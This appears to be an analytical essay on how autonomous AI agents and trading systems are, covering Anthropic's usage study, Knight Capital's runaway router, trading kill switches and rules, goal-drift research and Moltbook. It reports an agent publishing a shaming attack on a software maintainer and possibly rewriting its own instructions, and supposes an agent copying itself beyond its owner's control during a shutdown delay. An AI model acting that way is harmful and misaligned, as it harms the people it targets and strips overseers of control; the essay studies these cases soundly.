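The study that Anthropic published in February 2026 gives some idea of how common the different parts of autonomy are. It used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public interface for developers. The calls came from thousands of customers, but Anthropic couldn't link them to one another, so it had to judge each in isolation. The study also used data from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, but only in a single product that people use overwhelmingly for programming.

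In the first source, 80 percent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, which leaves about 200,000 calls from agents with no visible safeguard. A human appeared to be in the loop for 73 percent of the calls, which leaves about 270,000 with no visible human involvement. At least 7 percent of the calls must therefore have come from agents that had a safeguard but no human in the loop, a pattern consistent with autonomy in action but not in permissions. Only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

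People were involved in some way in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks, but in only 67 percent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users.

Claude made all these classifications. Anthropic's staff validated the results against internal data where they could, but the company's privacy rules prevented them from checking the underlying data by hand. Claude may miss a safeguard if an operator runs an agent in a locked container and doesn't mention it in the prompt. It may also count a safeguard that doesn't work if the prompt tells the agent to ask before it acts but no software enforces this. The percentages count calls rather than agents, so a coding agent that makes 500 calls counts 500 times as much as an assistant that makes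 one. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the sample.

Claude also rated the calls for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the ratings over groups of similar actions. Routine checks on whether a computer system was running scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. This complicates Mitchell and colleagues' claim that risk rises with autonomy, because risk evidently also depends on what the agent can access. They could still argue that an agent that retrieved medical records with less supervision would be riskier. One group, in which agents hid code for stealing passwords to online services, scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, but Anthropic believes that many such alarming cases were safety tests.

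The Claude Code data measure how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and barely changed, but the longest stretches grew. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent with bigger jobs.

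Other figures fit that explanation. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The rise in full automatic approval as users gain experience also fits. But Claude Code asks for approval of every action unless the user changes the settings, so some of that rise may come from users finding a setting they had wanted from the start.

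These figures measure autonomy in action and, more loosely, permissions. They don't show whether an agent adopted a goal of its own or could have kept running if its operator had stopped paying. They also cover only one winter and come from a single company, which sells the product. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It builds on the earlier work but is mainly about whether people without coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical tasks.

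*Defining AI Agents*, a September 2026 survey by Mia Lassiter and Brinnae Bent of Duke University, says that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. It bases this claim on a single citation rather than its own findings. The cited article, by Jovanović and Campbell, appeared in the magazine *Computer* in early 2025, so it can't be evidence about the agents that companies released over the following year and a half.

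Lassiter and Bent also don't specify which meaning of "fully autonomous" they intend, though they reproduce four scales in the same part of the survey. If the top level of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale requires an agent to do every task there is, the sentence is surely true. The top level of the scale from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, is a system that acts without human involvement. The agent that fixes the checkout page while the owner sleeps would arguably reach that level, as it does the top level of Feng and his colleagues' scale. The fourth scale, by Morris and colleagues, runs from AI as a tool to AI as an agent and describes its top level only as "fully autonomous AI", so it can't be used to decide whether the sentence is true. In a note under that scale, Lassiter and Bent make a weaker claim, that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

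## Trading systems that act without human approval

On the morning of 1 August 2012, a program at the American broker Knight Capital made an average of about 1,500 share trades a second for 45 minutes, too fast for anyone to approve each one. If acting without approval is enough for full autonomy, trading programs had it years before anyone built an agent from a language model. But Knight had written the program for a narrow purpose, and it owned the program, the servers and the money.

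The term "algorithmic trading" can cover trades with or without human approval. European law applies it when a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, such as its price or size. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) explains that using an algorithm for anything beyond routing orders or processing finished trades can bring trading under the definition, even where a human intervenes. A trader who approves every order her software suggests may therefore be trading algorithmically. This section is about systems that send orders without anyone looking at them first.

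### How an order reaches the exchange

The EU's technical standard for algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, distinguishes programs that decide what to buy or sell from programs that carry out the decision. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) of 19.7.2016* (2016) contains the text. In a firm that automates both jobs, an order typically travels like this:

1. A strategy program analyses prices and other data and decides to buy or sell something.
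2. An execution program splits the decision into smaller orders and chooses when to send each one. Brokers call the original order the parent and the smaller ones its children.
3. A risk check compares each child order with the firm's limits and rejects any that break them.
4. A router sends the remaining orders to one or more exchanges, which match them with other people's orders.
5. The exchanges report the completed trades, and the firm's systems update its position, meaning how much it now holds or owes.

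Imagine a fund whose strategy program decides to buy 10,000 shares in a paper manufacturer at about $20 each. The execution program splits this into 100 orders of 100 shares, worth $2,000 apiece. The fund's managers have set these limits:

| Limit | The managers' setting |
|---|---|
| Permitted instruments | Shares in 50 named companies |
| Price band | No order to buy this share above $21 |
| Order value | No single order above $5,000 |
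| Position | No more than 12,000 shares in any one company |
| Capital | No more than $1 million at risk in total |
| Kill switch | Cancels every order still waiting at an exchange |

If a bug turns one child order into an order for all 10,000 shares, the risk check rejects it because $200,000 is far above the limit for one order. A bug that sends the correct 100-share order over and over is harder to catch. Every copy has a normal price and size, so the program can buy until it reaches the position limit, after 120 orders. If nobody has connected the position limit to the risk check, the capital limit stops the program after 500 orders. If nobody has connected either limit, the program keeps buying until a person notices.

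The kill switch can cancel an order that is waiting for a seller, but it can't undo a purchase once a seller has accepted. A program whose orders are matched almost immediately may leave very little to cancel, and the firm also has to stop the program from sending more orders.

### A five-second pause

American share prices fell abruptly on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 and then rebounded, in what is now called the Flash Crash. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) presents the conclusions of a joint investigation by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The commissions themselves expressed no view on the staff's analysis.

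The investigators focused on one very large sale of E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. According to the Los Angeles Times (2010), an algorithm carried out the sale in 20 minutes "with no human participation". The algorithm had no price limit, so it kept selling as prices fell, which drove them down further. Other traders then sold shares and other securities. Some high-frequency trading firms' programs stopped trading, and prices fell even faster. Investors had already been nervous about Europe's economy before the sale began, and the Dow Jones index was already down 2.5 percent for the day.

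The exchange where E-minis trade had software designed to interrupt this kind of slide. At 2:45:28 p.m., exactly when the contract reached its lowest price of the day, the software paused trading in it for five seconds. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) explains that traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange did not complete any trades. The pause was meant to prevent an avalanche, in which falling prices trigger automatic sell orders that push prices down further.

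The timing alone doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery, since the exchange designed it to start during sharp price moves, and prices might have recovered anyway. But FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that members of an advisory committee on the crash thought the pause had worked well, and worried only that five seconds might be too short if important news broke. Researchers also disagree about what started the crash. The US government later partly blamed deceptive orders by a trader named Navinder Sarao, but some who have studied the order records think this is very unlikely.

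The selling algorithm had plenty of autonomy in action, since it kept selling in conditions that would have made many human brokers call the client. But a person or firm had decided to sell the contracts, and the algorithm carried out that decision without a price limit, which somebody could have set. The pause was also automatic, though the exchange's staff had already chosen the conditions that would trigger it.

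The firms that switched off their programs may each have protected themselves, but together they made the fall worse, so a kill switch is not always as safe as people usually assume.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 for brokers with direct access to American markets. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker to set limits in advance and have its systems reject orders that exceed them, but it doesn't require anyone to approve individual orders. The limits must cover the total credit or capital at risk, for each customer and for the broker itself. The systems must also catch orders with the wrong price or size and orders that look like duplicates. Only people and accounts authorised by the broker may use its trading systems, and its surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed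 trades.

The broker must keep these financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so it can't leave them to a customer whose program is doing the trading. On paper, this means a trading program has no autonomy in permissions. The broker must also review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

Knight was subject to this rule when its program went wrong. It was a large broker whose trading made up about ten percent of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, SMARS, received parent orders from other parts of the company and sent child orders to the exchanges. SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the regulator's case against the company, traces the failure back nine years:

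- In 2003 Knight stopped using a feature of SMARS called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
- In 2005 it moved the function that counted how many shares Power Peg had already traded. That function told Power Peg when to stop. Nobody retested the feature afterwards.
- In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was about to begin. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched Power Peg on.
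- A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed.

On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag activated Power Peg. Because its counter was gone, Power Peg kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete, but this information never reached SMARS.

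On the eighth server, SMARS turned 212 small orders from retail customers into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. By the time Knight stopped sending orders, after about 45 minutes, it had bought roughly $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back. It eventually lost over $460 million on these positions. The trades also moved market prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than ten percent and Knight accounted for more than half of all trading.

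From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" to a group of employees. The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to find the problem. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and the employees generally didn't read such messages.

When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an account used for unmatched trades. The account had a $2 million limit. Because Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could block an order, it ended the episode with positions more than 3,000 times that size. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, so staff had to remember it. The screen also sent no automatic alerts, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Several kinds of trade passed through the account, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the position was coming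 from.

Knight had no procedure for an incident like this. Its technicians looked for the fault while SMARS kept sending orders to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made things worse because those servers still held Power Peg and incoming orders now activated it there as well.

Several of Knight's systems checked orders before they reached SMARS, but none compared the orders SMARS sent out with the orders it had received. A limit on how far an order's price could differ from the market price didn't apply to orders that customers had placed before the opening, which included all 212. Knight had software that stopped trading automatically when losses passed a limit, but it covered only certain strategies in one trading group, and SMARS had no similar control.

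Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The certification that Knight's chief executive signed in March 2012, about five months before the incident, was also faulty. It stated that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule but did not state that its controls complied, and he hadn't noticed the difference.

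SMARS repeated a step that morning because someone had moved the code that made it stop. It had no aim of its own and wasn't defying Knight. The same fault in a label printer would have produced too many labels. SMARS also lacked autonomy in permissions. Knight had failed to restrict it properly but still controlled its access, since SMARS couldn't have reconnected itself if someone had disconnected it.

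Knight's system, though, was about as autonomous as it could be in carrying out trades. In Anthropic's usage data, even the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code lasted about as long as the Knight incident, roughly 45 minutes. But a person can intervene far more usefully when those 45 minutes contain hundreds of actions than when they contain millions.

### What RTS 6 requires

The European standard, which the Commission adopted in 2016, requires some of the controls that Knight lacked, though it applies to European investment firms and not to American brokers. Before a firm deploys or substantially updates a trading algorithm that executes orders, someone chosen by senior management must authorise it. The firm must set limits beforehand on the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the positions, and the number of exchanges. It must also record who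 made each important change to the software and who approved it.

Once the algorithm is running, most controls are automatic. Software must block orders that fall outside the price bands or are of unusual size, and it must cap the number of messages the firm sends to an exchange. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must disable itself until a designated staff member turns it back on. This requirement addresses the fault in Power Peg, which could repeat itself indefinitely.

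Staff must also watch trading in real time and receive alerts within five seconds of an unexpected event. Each year the firm must test whether its systems can cope with twice the highest volume of trades and messages from the previous six months. A monitoring screen that falls behind on a busy day, as Knight's did, ought to fail this test.

So the standard puts people on the loop during normal trading and in the loop for exceptions. If the firm still wants to place an order that the automatic controls have blocked, risk management staff must verify it and a designated person must authorise it.

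RTS 6 also requires "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, clarified in *Kill functionality* (2017) that this doesn't have to be a single button. A firm can use a combination of switches and procedures, as long as one decision can withdraw all of its orders, or any subset of them, at once. ESMA also recommended gradual procedures to avoid disrupting the market, and RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly conditions.

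ESMA (2026) published a further, non-binding briefing in February for the national authorities that supervise these firms, because the authorities had been applying the rules differently. It covers testing, outsourcing and limits on orders, and touches on the growing use of AI.

Rule 15c3-5 already required enforceable capital limits in August 2012, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the company satisfied it. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. An investigator assessing a trading program's autonomy would need to see which limits can actually reject an order, rather than which ones appear in a policy.

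### "If we all die, it would keep trading"

In January 2016 the Hong Kong company Aidyia started a hedge fund in which AI made all the stock trades. Aidyia's chief scientist, Ben Goertzel, told a reporter, "If we all die, it would keep trading." Metz (2016) wrote in *The Rise of the Artificially Intelligent Hedge Fund* that Goertzel meant this literally.

The system combined several forms of AI, including one inspired by genetic evolution and another based on probabilistic logic. Every day it analysed market prices, trading volumes and economic data, then identified and executed trades by itself. It earned 2 percent on its first day, according to IEET's *Ben Goertzel Feature Article in WIRED* (2016), on a pool of money whose size the company didn't disclose. One day's return is very weak evidence of a fund's quality, and it doesn't show how long the fund would run unattended.

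Metz also noted that Goertzel and his colleagues had built the system and would keep modifying it as needed. They, not the software, had decided that it should trade stocks for profit.

Goertzel was describing what the system could do, and nobody has tested it. If he meant only Aidyia's staff, his remark is plausible. The program might have gone on placing orders until a bill went unpaid, a broker closed the account or a data supplier changed its format. If he meant everyone, the fund would have lost the people who run the exchanges and power stations, and it would soon have had nobody to trade with. A thermostat in an abandoned house would also keep adjusting the heating for a while. Both systems would continue because nobody was there to stop them, which is a weaker form of autonomy than continuing when somebody wants to stop them and can't.

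The situation in the remark would also breach EU rules. A firm covered by RTS 6 must have staff monitoring its algorithms whenever they are sending orders. Without staff, the limit on repeated executions should eventually disable the system, and no one would be there to turn it back on.

Sentient, a Silicon Valley company with a similar fund, disclosed more about what people still controlled. Its chief science officer, Babak Hodjat, said the system wrote its own strategies and "gives us commands" about what to buy, how much and when to get out. According to Metz, the company could adjust certain risk settings, but otherwise the system ran without human help. If staff carried out the commands by hand, however, they were still in the loop.

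XBRL International's *The Machines Are Trading Now* reported that Sentient also had "a red button" for use "if all hell breaks loose". Sentient traded only its own money. A former employee was surprised that the system traded at a profit through an unprecedented downgrade of US government debt, because its historical data contained no comparable event. This is some evidence that the system could handle unfamiliar conditions, but it comes from one person's recollection, and Sentient had published no results.

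The system ran on spare capacity from what Hodjat said were "millions" of processors, mostly not owned by Sentient, in data centres, internet cafes and gaming centres. Although no single machine was essential, the system did not have autonomy over its resources, because the companies that operated the computers could withdraw them and Sentient could stop using them.

Suppose the fund in the earlier example replaces its strategy program with a language model and tells it to make as much money as it can. The model could read the news, invent a strategy that no programmer had thought of and explain it in a memo. It would have more room for choice than SMARS, which only divided up the orders it received. But the risk check would still reject an order for $6,000 of paper shares, however clever the strategy. If the model decided to bet on falling prices instead of rising ones, it would be choosing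 a new subgoal, but it would still be pursuing the profit goal that the fund assigned.

A trading system can have strong autonomy in how it acts while people keep control of its objective and money. At Knight, Aidyia and Sentient, people chose the objective, supplied or raised the capital, and took the profits and losses. Some agents now hold their own crypto wallets, which makes it less obvious who owns the money, but none of these three did.

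### When the damage is faster than the kill switch

A critic can object that this overstates human control, because a control that can't take effect until most of the harm is done isn't meaningful. Knight's managers had authority over SMARS and could have disconnected its servers at any point during the 45 minutes, but that authority did not prevent the loss of $460 million.

The arithmetic supports the objection. If a faulty system loses r dollars a minute, people have to stop it within L ÷ r minutes to keep the loss below L. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. To keep the 2012 loss to the same size, at an average of $10.2 million a minute, its staff would have had about 44 seconds. An alert after five seconds, the limit under RTS 6, would have come after a loss of roughly $850,000, and somebody would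 still have had to read it, believe it and find the right switch. These figures are rough, because Knight didn't lose money at a steady rate and its final loss depended on the prices at which it got rid of the shares.

NASA had a similar problem with Deep Space 1, whose distance from Earth delayed every command by minutes. The SEC's finding about Knight suggests the solution NASA used, which was to make the important decisions beforehand. A simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missing code, according to the SEC, and so could a procedure for reading the 97 emails. With an automatic capital limit, people would have chosen the figure days or years earlier, and the software would have enforced it at the same speed as SMARS, without waiting for approval.

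The objection therefore works against controls that need a person to react, but much less well against limits that people set in advance. Those limits, however, catch only failures that someone anticipated or that happen to exceed them. Knight had set several limits, and 4 million trades got past them. After the test-data incident, the company had also fixed only the system involved, without asking whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

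Knight did eventually stop SMARS, so the router never permanently escaped its owner's control. Someone who holds that people always grant the autonomy could cite this in reply. But for most of that morning Knight could not prevent the harm, and that ability usually matters more to a buyer or regulator than being able to stop the system eventually.

The delay doesn't make SMARS fully autonomous, either. The router acted alone for longer, but it gained no new goal and no control over its own servers. The danger of such a period depends on what the system can do during it. SMARS could only send more orders. An agent with a command line and a payment account might spend the same 45 minutes copying files to a computer that the agent's owner doesn't control, and shutting down the agent afterwards wouldn't delete those copies.

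## Whether a deployed system has set its own goals

Agents built on language models can write down an aim, give reasons for it and act on it for days. This makes it harder to judge whether they set their own goals than it is for Knight Capital's router, which nobody thinks decided for itself to buy $3.5 billion of shares. In early 2026, agents on Moltbook appeared to found a religion, and another agent published an attack on a software developer, apparently without being told to. Some people took these events as signs that agents had begun to set their own goals.

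### Subgoals, drift and new final goals

An agent invents a subgoal when its task needs a step that nobody specified. Coding agents do this routinely. The stationery shop's agent, told to keep the shelves stocked, might decide to find out when the schools reopen. This may surprise the owner, but the agent will drop the subgoal if it doesn't help to stock the shelves.

An agent drifts when its behaviour moves away from its assigned goal without the agent adopting another. For example, after 300 emails from a pen supplier, a shop's agent may order a few more pens each week. If the owner restarts it with the original instructions and an empty history, its orders should return to normal.

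An agent adopts a new final goal when it pursues something for its own sake, even if its assigned task suffers. The shop's agent would be doing this if it kept buying pens while the paper ran out. The finality argument doesn't rule this out for agents built on language models, because they may not plan the way the argument requires.

### Agents left without a task

One way to look for self-chosen goals is to give a system no task. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) tested this with six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, running each three times. In every run, the harness queried the model for ten cycles, and the model's closing note in one cycle became its starting point in the next. The model could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied but didn't start conversations. It couldn't run code or affect anything outside the experiment.

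The prompt stated that the model had no external task and could do what it wanted. But it also described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and included the instruction "you must proactively choose what to explore". The model therefore still had an instruction to explore, though nobody had specified what.

In seven of the 18 runs, the agent gave itself a project. In one, OpenAI's o3 began by recalling what it knew about ant colonies. It then invented a new version of an ant-inspired algorithm in which simulated ants mark bad routes as well as good ones, and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it reasoned through the code and found four bugs. In four other runs, the agent conducted experiments on itself. In the remaining seven, it wrote philosophy about its own nature.

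The choice of model predicted much of this. GPT-5 and o3 took up projects in all six of their runs, and Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy in all three of its runs. Only Grok 4 did all three things. Szeider set the randomness of the models' output very low, which may partly explain why repeated runs were alike, although Grok 4 ran at the lowest setting and still varied. Szeider thinks the most plausible explanation for the behaviour is the models' training on text written by people.

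The operator may also have influenced some runs. When one agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked about its purpose, the operator answered that the experiment was meant to observe "what emerges" when an agent can investigate whatever interests it. The agent then chose emergence as its first topic.

Later in that run, the agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by sending the operator a message. Instead, it began by rereading its notes about itself, and said it had "felt a strong internal pull" to do so. One wrong prediction is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to rely on an agent's own account of why it pursues a goal.

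An agent's stated reasons for having a goal could depend on its history, as models' ratings of their own experience did in another of Szeider's tests. After the tenth cycle, Szeider had different models take over the finished runs and rate their own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (on a par with a human's). Grok 4 gave an average rating of 1.0 after its own runs but 9.3 after taking over Claude Sonnet 4's. The model was the same both times, so the difference came from the text it had inherited.

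No agent requested more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session. These were 2025 models with few tools and only ten cycles, so this is weak evidence about what today's agents would do with internet access and a month to run.

### How agents drift

Other researchers have given agents a goal and measured how well they keep to it. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to depart from a neutral baseline, either when it faces competing goals in its environment or after it has spent time pursuing another goal as a means to an end.

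In the shop, the baseline would be how the agent spends its 500 dollars in an ordinary week. Suppose it normally spends 450 dollars on paper and ink, but only 300 after a month of emails from the pen supplier. The 150-dollar difference would measure its drift.

All the agents that Arike and colleagues tested tended to drift from their goals more when they had to adapt over a long period and when the researchers put them under adversarial pressure. Some kept to their goals much better than others. Follow-up tests suggested that agents drift partly because they become more likely to continue the patterns in the text they are working from as that text grows longer.

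This could make a subgoal outlast its purpose. For example, an owner might ask the agent to stock up on pens for one large school order and then return to normal. After several weeks, the agent's history would consist mostly of pen orders, and it might place another instead of returning to normal. An observer might conclude that the agent had developed a liking for pens, when it was only continuing a pattern.

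*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), which drew on the same team's code, also concludes that pressure from an agent's context can undermine its goals. It cites Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), a simulation in which agents manage a vending machine. Even capable models sometimes failed catastrophically over runs of more than 20 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes). An agent can fail at its assigned goal in this way without having set itself a new one.

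Something similar seems to happen outside the laboratory. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents on Moltbook for a month. After an agent's post received many upvotes, the agent posted more, and its later posts moved further from the personality declared in its profile. A declared personality isn't quite a goal, and an agent may imitate a popular post only because it has just read it. But the agents' behaviour changed without their owners rewriting the profiles, so an owner could easily mistake drift for independence.

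### Moltbook

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook in late January 2026 as a place where bots could spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind", according to Fortune. A bot has spare time only if someone keeps it running without a task. Most of Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, which has a "heartbeat" setting that wakes an agent at regular intervals, at least four hours apart for Moltbook. On each visit the agent read some posts, decided whether to write anything and went dormant again.

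The security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and alter Moltbook's database. In *Hacking Moltbook*, Wiz reported that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. One person could register millions of agents with a simple loop. People could also post as agents, and the site had no way to check whether an agent was an AI system.

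The ratio shows that somebody inflated the number of agents, but it doesn't show who wrote the posts, since one person could own 88 agents that all posted unprompted. Evidence about particular posts is more useful. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, shared one that called for private spaces where people couldn't watch the bots. According to Business Today (2026), MIT Technology Review found that a person posing as a bot had written it. Some researchers nevertheless accepted the site's description of itself. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) says that there are "no human users in the interaction loop".

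Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, which develops agents for businesses, claimed the opposite in the article that Schneier on Security quotes, writing that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". That is true of setting up an agent, but an agent on a heartbeat could write a post nobody had requested.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the heartbeat to estimate how often this happened. An agent that follows its schedule should post at fairly even intervals, but the timing should be irregular if a person keeps stepping in. Li measured the irregularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a value of about 0.2. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same average but give about 1.4.

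Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting and values above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent fell in the first group and 54.8 percent in the second, with the rest in between. Li then looked for the first account to post on each of six themes that had made headlines:

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall in the theme's share of posts after an outage | Li's explanation |
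|---|---|---|---|
| AI consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | People |
| "Crustafarianism", a lobster-themed religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | People |
| Manifestos against humanity | Mixed | 7.2-fold | People |
| Promotion of cryptocurrencies | Irregular | 2.5-fold | People |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Moltbook's own suggestions to agents |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

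Li concludes that people drove most of the viral stories, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. None of the accounts that came first had regular timing, which could be chance, since only about 15% of the classified accounts did. Four classified accounts picked at random would have about an even chance (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51) of including none with regular timing. The themes may also have declined because the novelty wore off.

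Li also had no posts of known origin to test the method on, and the main check on it is inconsistent. Moltbook went offline on 31 January and reset every agent's login. Li reports that 87.7 percent of the accounts posting in the first six hours after it reopened had irregular timing, and infers that agents under human influence returned first. Li contradicts this elsewhere by saying that agents on a heartbeat resumed before the people did. An agent with regular timing would also have needed somebody to log it in again.

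Even a perfect version of this test would measure whether an agent acts on its own, not whether it sets its own goals. An agent might post about its religion every four hours without any help because its owner had told it to be a prophet. In one part of Li's data, four highly automated accounts, probably a bot farm, produced about a third of the comments, nearly all on a single day.

Judging whether a deployed system has set its own goals requires reading its instructions. An OpenClaw agent's owner describes its character and beliefs in a text file called SOUL.md, and Moltbook supplied another file that suggested topics. *When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes that the agents "are not fully autonomous", because their owners' files determine what they believe and which topics they take up.

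That probably overstates the owners' control. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that the agents' behaviour changed overnight when Moltbook imposed hard constraints, but that they largely ignored softer guidance. Their uniform vocabulary and flattering tone persisted when the instructions changed, which the study attributes to the underlying models. *MoltNet* also found that agents matched their declared personalities only weakly. So when an agent wrote about its own consciousness without being told to, the post most likely came from its training. Its model had learned from online forums, and somebody had put it on a forum for AI agents. It could write what seemed to fit that forum without having a goal of its own.

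### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account linked to an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make the library faster, and Shambaugh rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about his "prejudice", according to Simon Willison's Weblog (2026).

Shambaugh investigated the attack in a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog, beginning with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent was publicly active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 straight hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in. Shambaugh calls this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time.

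The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In a statement reproduced on The Shamblog, the operator said the agent's task was to find bugs in open-source scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator had also told it to blog often about its work and schedule its own reminders.

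The operator supervised the agent only lightly. The operator's messages were usually five to ten words long, and when the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. One line of the operator's statement, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", contradicts this, unless the operator left out the word "not". After the complaints began, the operator told the agent only that it "should act more professional", and left it running for six days after the attack.

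The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, call things out and not "stand down" when it was right. It had no instruction to attack anyone, and its one rule included not being "an asshole". It ended with an invitation for the agent to update the file as it learned who it was. A copy of one of Shambaugh's posts in the AI Incident Database quotes OpenClaw's default file, which includes the same invitation.

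Both the operator and the agent could therefore edit the standing instructions. The operator didn't know when the lines about not standing down and championing free speech were added or changed.

Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI. To support the last possibility, he cited Li's study as estimating that people posing as bots produced 54 percent of the activity on Moltbook. Li's figure is actually the share of classified accounts with irregular timing, and many of those may have been real agents whose owners sometimes prompted them.

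If Shambaugh's favoured explanation is right, the agent acted with a great deal of autonomy but didn't need a goal of its own to attack him. The operator had told it to get fixes into software projects, and Shambaugh was blocking one of them. By his account, the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the change, which makes the attack a subgoal of the operator's task, pursued in the manner that SOUL.md encouraged.

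The agent also wrote that its mission was to "bootstrap my existence by creating value through code". This sounds more like a final goal of its own, but Shambaugh couldn't tell whether a person or the agent had chosen its focus on open-source software, and the agent's work on matplotlib was exactly what the operator had asked for.

The agent may have written the combative parts of SOUL.md itself, which would be a stronger case for self-chosen goals. Neither Szeider's agents nor Knight's router could rewrite their standing instructions and then act on them in later sessions. Shambaugh thinks the truth lies somewhere between the operator writing a combative file and the agent making it combative through its own edits.

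Even so, the disputed lines describe how the agent should behave, not what it should aim for. The agent had spent time on Moltbook early on and could have picked up its tone there, in which case the edits would be drift rather than a deliberate change. The operator's disclosure did not include dated copies of SOUL.md, which would show what changed and when, or the agent's logs from those moments, which might show whether it had weighed any reasons.

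### "Do what you like"

A critic can object that explaining everything by instructions or training is too easy. Szeider told o3 in a prompt that it could do what it wanted, and no person chose ants for it, just as a mother who tells her son to spend Saturday however he likes hasn't decided that he will go fishing.

Some Moltbook agents had even broader permission. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes a configuration, nicknamed Maverick, in which the agent is told that it has "FULL autonomy to act independently on Moltbook" and should choose its own topics without waiting for people. The agent is also told that it is "better to engage than stay silent". An agent that posted constantly under these instructions would be following them, but its positions in arguments would have come from the model.

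A model whose dispositions came from training could still have set its own goals. The test, as with the shopkeeper's daughter, is whether it could examine a goal and give it up.

One of Szeider's runs offers a little evidence that a model might pass. Claude Opus 4.1 had connected its own nature to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of mathematical proof. When the operator challenged the connection, the agent conceded that it had a "tendency toward aesthetic rather than rigorous connections" and turned to scientific theories of consciousness. The agent seems to have changed its project in response to a reason. But language models often agree with whoever is talking to them, so the evidence would be stronger if the agent had also rejected a bad objection.

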